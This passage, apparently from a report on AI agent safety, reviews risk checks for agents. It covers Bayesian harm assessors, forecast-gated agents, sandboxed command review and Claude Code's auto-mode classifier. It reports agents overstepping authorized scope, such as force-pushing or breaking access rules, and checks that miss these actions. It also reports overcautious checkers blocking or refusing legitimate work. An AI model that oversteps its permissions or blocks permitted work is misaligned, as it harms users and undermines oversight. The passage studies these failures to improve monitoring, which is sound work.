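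*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses similar mathematics for a separate assessor whose only role is to reject actions that are too likely to cause harm. The paper assumes that one of the agent's theories is right, but the assessor does not know which. Averaging the theories' forecasts could hide a correct warning, so the assessor uses the highest forecast probability of harm among the theories that are still plausible.

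To decide which theories are plausible, the assessor ranks them by probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the running total, meaning its own probability plus those of all the theories above it. Here is an invented example:

| Theory | Probability | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Second | 30% | 33% | 2% |
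| Third | 8% | 8% | 20% |
| Fourth | 2% | 2% | 90% |

The average forecast, weighted by probability, is about 4%. If α is 10%, the assessor keeps the first two theories and estimates the risk at 2%. If α is 5%, the estimate is 20%, and if α is 1%, it is 90%.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the estimate will never be below the true chance of harm. This holds if α is less than δ multiplied by the true theory's starting probability. If the true theory started at 10% and the designer accepts a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, α has to be below 0.5%. In the table, an α that small gives an estimate of 90%, so the assessor would block the action under almost any limit.

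They also give a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed source. The assessor multiplies each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the forecast of the theory with the highest result. After enough data, this forecast is at least as high as the true chance of harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and an agent's observations are rarely independent, because its own actions affect what it sees next.

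Both bounds require the true theory to be on the list with a starting probability above zero. The designer doesn't have to write an exact rule for what counts as harm, but the system needs some source of information about what does. Bengio and colleagues leave building that source to later work.

They tested the assessor in a simple game in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions with unknown average rewards. The game "exploded" if a reward went above a threshold, so the actions that looked most rewarding were also the most dangerous. Each game lasted up to 25 turns and ended early if the assessor rejected every action.

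Over 10,000 games, a very low α led the assessor to reject almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, the assessor rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the assessor performed much like one that used the average forecast, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment gives little reason to prefer the bound to the average in practice, although only the bound has a guarantee.

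The risk limit for each action also matters. Even an assessor that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths when the limit was 10%, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

### How caution ends in paralysis

In both designs, a stronger guarantee requires the agent to consider less likely theories. With enough theories, at least one will predict disaster for almost any given action, including doing nothing. Every option then has an equally terrible worst case, so the rule can't choose between them. At that point, Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor, and in Bengio and colleagues' game the run ends.

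Caution can also prevent the agent from learning that it is too cautious. If the storage agent never deletes or checks old-looking volumes, it never collects the evidence that most of them are unused, and its upper bound stays at 20%. The mentor partly solves this, because the agent can learn by watching the mentor take the action it avoids. Bengio and colleagues also suggest a mentor, and they list limiting excessive caution as an unsolved problem.

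An easier remedy is for the designer to limit which theories count. The storage agent could ignore any disaster that is equally likely under all its options, since such a disaster can't affect the choice. It could also require some evidence for a theory before letting that theory block an action. Both steps weaken the formal guarantee, and the second could exclude the true theory.

### When stopping is unsafe

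An agent that rejects all its options still does something. Stewart mentions that some decision theorists assume an agent can always abstain or keep things as they are. Even if it can, doing so may not be safe. In the exploding game, a run that ended early lost only its remaining reward. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, discussed earlier, likewise doesn't treat refusals as automatically safe.

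For a self-driving car, stopping is often a sensible fallback. In a tunnel, a stationary car may be hit from behind or block an ambulance, so driving slowly to the exit would usually be safer. But if the brakes are failing, stopping at once may be safer. The right fallback depends on where the car is and what has gone wrong, and a car whose sensors have failed may be unable to determine either.

Software has the same problem when it leaves a job half done. If an agent moving money between two accounts stops after the withdrawal and before the deposit, the money is in neither. The agent can stop safely before the withdrawal or after the deposit. An agent that becomes cautious in the middle can do more harm than one that refuses the job or finishes it.

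An agent should choose its fallback before it starts, while it can still refuse the task without leaving work half done. It can check what would happen if it stopped after each step of the plan. If stopping at some point would cause harm, it can reorder the steps, prepare a way to undo them, or treat several steps as one that it must either complete or not begin. If the fallback is to ask a person, the agent also needs to know that someone will answer in time and what it will do if nobody does.

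The storage agent may be able to leave the disk full if the nightly job produces a report that can wait until morning. But if the job makes the company's backups, doing nothing leaves every customer's recent data without a copy for a night.

Compressing the log files (C) also needs a safe stopping point. If the agent deletes an original before finishing the compressed copy, an interruption could destroy the log. The agent should write the copy, check that it opens and only then delete the original. Each copy needs spare space, which is scarce on a nearly full disk, so the agent should start with the smallest files.

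## Testing whether the risk step makes the agent safer

A risk step is worth having only if the agent does less harm with it than without it. Good forecasts don't guarantee this, because the agent may ignore them. Less harm isn't enough either, because an agent that does nothing causes little direct harm. A test therefore has to measure several things together:

- Misses: the share of dangerous actions that the step lets through.
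- False alarms: the share of harmless actions that it stops. These can also make an agent less safe in the long run, since *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) warns that frustrated users may switch the check off.
- Task completion: how much of its work the agent still finishes.
- Cost and delay: the extra computing and waiting.
- Effect on decisions: whether the content of a forecast changes what the agent does.

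As noted earlier, high accuracy can hide misses, and those misses can be expensive. Suppose the storage agent considers deleting 1,000 old-looking volumes, of which 20 are live, and a designer compares two checks:

| | Check that never raises an alarm | Check that sometimes does |
|---|---|---|
| Live volumes missed | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Unused volumes wrongly flagged | 0 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 94.9% |
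| Cost of the errors | 20,000 | about 2,270 |

Each miss loses 1,000 in value. Each false alarm loses 5.5, because the agent gets 4.5 for compressing log files when it could have gotten 10 for deleting the volume. The useless check is more accurate, but its errors lose almost nine times as much value in total as the other check's.

### Advisory and binding forecasts

Zhao and colleagues, who tested how well models predict harm, also tested what agents do with the predictions. Four models worked as agents in two simulated environments. One, HarnessAudit, contains office tasks with limits on which tools and data the agent may use. The other, IS-Bench, contains household tasks. Each agent worked under three conditions:

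- With no forecast, it chose its actions as usual.
- With an advisory forecast, it could ask a world model what a proposed action might lead to, and then do as it liked. The world model was normally the same language model as the agent.
- With a binding forecast, the system checked proposed actions and blocked those with too high a predicted risk. The agent then revised the action, and the system checked it again. SafePred uses a similar arrangement.

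In the office tasks, safety adherence and completion are each scored from 0 to 100. The safety score falls when an agent oversteps its limits, and the completion score includes partial credit for unfinished work.

| Model | Adherence: no forecast | Adherence: advisory | Adherence: binding | Completion: no forecast | Completion: binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
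| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Binding forecasts raised adherence for all four models. Qwen's adherence rose 8.3 points with little loss in completion, but GPT-5.6-Terra's rose 5.8 points while its completion fell 4.7 points. Advisory forecasts helped two models and hurt the other two.

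Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report three separate scores for Qwen without forecasts, ranging from 76.8 to 78.8. Gemini's gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger than that 2-point range. The benefit for Qwen also shrank to between 2.7 and 3.7 points when a different model supplied the binding forecasts.

In the household tasks, the main safety measure was the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and checks confirmed it had done so safely. Binding forecasts raised this share from 20% to 33% for Gemini but lowered it for the other three models, most of all for GLM, from 28% to 21%. Completion rates alone would have been misleading about safety, because without forecasts Gemini, GLM and GPT-5.6-Terra each finished over 96% of the household tasks, but none had confirmed safe success in more than 29%.

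GPT-5.6-Terra's household results are another reason for caution. Its confirmed safe success was 22% when the advisory forecast was available and 27.5% when it wasn't, even though it never consulted the forecast. Either the offer of a forecast changed its behaviour, or this score can vary by more than five points by chance.

Binding forecasts also increased the use of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Average use per office task rose from about 135,000 tokens to 850,000, or 6.3 times as many. In the household tasks, it roughly tripled.

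### Whether the forecast changed the decision

When advisory forecasts were available, agents consulted them in 25% to 47% of office tasks, depending on the model, and usually then changed their next action. However, at most 20% of the recorded results were corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one, and GPT-5.6-Terra made no such corrections.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the forecasts mattered by altering the binding ones. In one version, they kept the forecaster's judgement of whether each action was risky but replaced its explanation with unrelated text. Qwen's adherence rose from 85.1 to 88.6, while its completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. They treat this as evidence that safety gains don't require the agent to use the forecast's content, but the system still had the original risk judgements, so it could still block the right actions. The explanations may mainly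 have helped the agent find another way to finish the task.

Another version reversed the forecasts, so the system blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Qwen's adherence rose to 90.1, but its completion fell to 13.7. Gemini scored 100 for adherence and 4.7 for completion. An agent that can hardly do anything has few chances to break a rule, so a high adherence score means little without a completion score.

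They also replaced the forecasts with real results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. This barely changed Qwen's adherence. Gemini's adherence was 82.4, compared with 72.2 under ordinary binding forecasts, and its completion was slightly higher. Better evidence seems to help some agents, although both agents still broke rules later in their tasks.

A risk check can also allow an action it blocked earlier, even though the hazard remains. In one household run, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The system blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the forecaster estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the system let the agent pour. The strip was still on, and the run failed its safety check. A system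 could prevent this by keeping a list of unresolved hazards and requiring evidence that each one is gone.

Forecasts also tend to get worse further ahead, and working through the intermediate steps one by one does not reliably fix this. When Qwen had the full safety rules for the office tasks, this method made its forecasts for the sixth step more accurate overall, but Qwen caught fewer of the unsafe actions.

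### Agents with a perfect simulator

Agents can fail to benefit from forecasts even when the forecasts are accurate. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models an exact copy of their environment to use as a simulator. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes into place and moving objects with a robot arm. An agent could try any action in the copy before taking it for real.

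Averaged across tasks, access to the simulator lowered the success rate of six models, raised it slightly for two and made no difference for one. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in about a fifth of tasks and improved only from 47% to 48% overall, although its success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%. Average success fell further when agents had to simulate before acting.

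Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often. This doesn't prove that the extra simulations caused the failures, because an agent may simulate more when a task is hard. But Qian and colleagues found many agents that kept replanning without making progress, much like Winfield's dithering robot.

In a related test with questions about images, models often used a simulation to confirm a guess they had already made. If the guess was wrong, a plausible simulation could make them more confident in it. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing the results.

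The models in this study are old, and the tests measured success rather than safety. But Zhao and colleagues recorded similar behaviour in newer models. One agent had prepared a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it. The forecast gave a risk of zero, so the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a violation of an access rule.

### Predicted and observed effects

For some actions, a system can observe the effects instead of predicting them. This is useful when a command's effects are hard to predict from its wording. For example, a command to clear old build files may delete only those files in one project but also delete the source code in another.

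For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated container and records its effects. A reviewing model then compares those effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

One test used 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version. Both versions had the same request and command, but in the harmless one, the command ran a program that did no damage. Blocking the main command in a harmless version was therefore a false alarm.

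| What the reviewing model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Using predicted effects prevented harm in only four more tasks than using observed ones. The difference in false alarms was much larger, and a test with only dangerous tasks would have missed it. The delay was modest, with a median of 3.2 seconds per review and about half a second more to run an approved command in the container.

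On a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper reduced harmful outcomes from 19.7% to 6.7%. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%, because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask.

The same researchers built both Caper and the test with twins, so independent results would be useful. Caper can't reverse effects outside its container, so it disables the network while a command runs. The storage agent could use this approach only if it had a realistic copy of the storage system. A trial on that copy might show that deleting a volume also deletes its backups.

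### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode is a risk step that people already use in everyday work. Claude Code used to ask the user before most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a classifier makes these decisions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes how it works:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, skip the classifier. So do actions covered by narrow rules that the user has set.
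2. Edits inside the project folder also skip it, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a fast filter. The filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter objects, the model reviews the action again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it stops and turns to the user.

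The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a dangerous action. When Anthropic added those explanations and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test of dangerous actions.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had allowed.

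| | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.4%, most blocks can be mistakes. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, the classifier would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be false alarms. This may be acceptable because the agent usually needs only one more attempt after a false alarm.

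In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had authorised. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) did not clearly permit the agent to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch.

Anthropic considers auto mode much safer than running without checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It also warns against using auto mode to replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode. Auto mode still doesn't automatically approve commands that it recognises as deleting critical folders.

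### Limits that nobody has stated

Claude Code's classifier did much worse in a later test by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), reported in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks with deliberately vague requests, such as deleting old files from a range of projects. The classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones.

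Much of the difference from Anthropic's figures probably comes from the test itself. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke limits that appeared in neither the user's request nor the earlier tool results, so a checker could hardly have enforced them. One such limit was that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

The researchers then added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its false alarms from 42% to 2%. Stating the limits also prevented mistakes before the checker had to catch them. In 384 new runs, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions, and the share of tasks that Claude Code left in the correct final state rose from 25% to 94%. Ordinary users may see a smaller benefit, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key and so left nothing out.

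Results from a test this small also vary by chance. With the original requests, the same 24 actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three occasions.

A stronger checking model cut misses from 10 to 1, but, as with the reversed forecasts, it did so by blocking more of the work. The model refused to answer all 197 requests for a second look, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

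### People who approve by habit

To judge a classifier, a designer has to know how well the alternative works. For Claude Code, the alternative is often asking the user to approve each action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

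Anthropic therefore tested people's attention directly, by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed only 6 that testers stopped. Testers also became less attentive during a session, catching about 17% of the commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change.

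These results are strong evidence that people approve by habit, but they may exaggerate the problem. The testers worked in a test environment and had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results while making auto mode the default in a product it sells. It did not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the study.

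Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for different work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

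Anthropic says auto mode does not eliminate risk, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. People may pay more attention when the agent asks about larger decisions. Users reject only 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections are probably about preferences rather than safety, but they show that people don't approve everything automatically.

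The content of a request for approval matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent's request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

A high approval rate is also poor evidence that an agent should have more authority. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving actions because they are tired or need to keep moving. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring outcomes separately. If users approve more actions without changes but also have to reverse more of them, the agent should not get more authority.

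### A test for the storage agent

The designer of the storage agent could create pairs of test volumes, one live and one unused, that look equally old. The two volumes in each pair have to differ in something the agent can find out, such as which programs use them, because otherwise no check could tell them apart. The agent then works through the volumes in a copy of the storage system, first without a risk step, then with an advisory one, and then with a binding one. Each time, the designer records which volumes the agent deletes, whether the nightly job has enough space, and how long the work takes.

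The test must include enough live volumes to measure how often the check misses one. By the earlier calculation, a check that costs 0.5 and raises no false alarms is worth running only if it misses fewer than about 9% of live volumes. If it misses none of 32 independent live volumes, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 9%. The agent's existing records contain only 10 live volumes, and if the check missed none of those, the upper bound would still be 26%.

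The designer can also swap the forecasts within each pair and make them advisory, so that they can't affect the result by blocking an action. An agent that relies on the forecasts should then keep more of the unused volumes and delete more of the live ones. If its choices stay the same, it may be using other evidence or ignoring the forecasts. The designer can find out which by hiding the list of programs that use each volume and running the test again.
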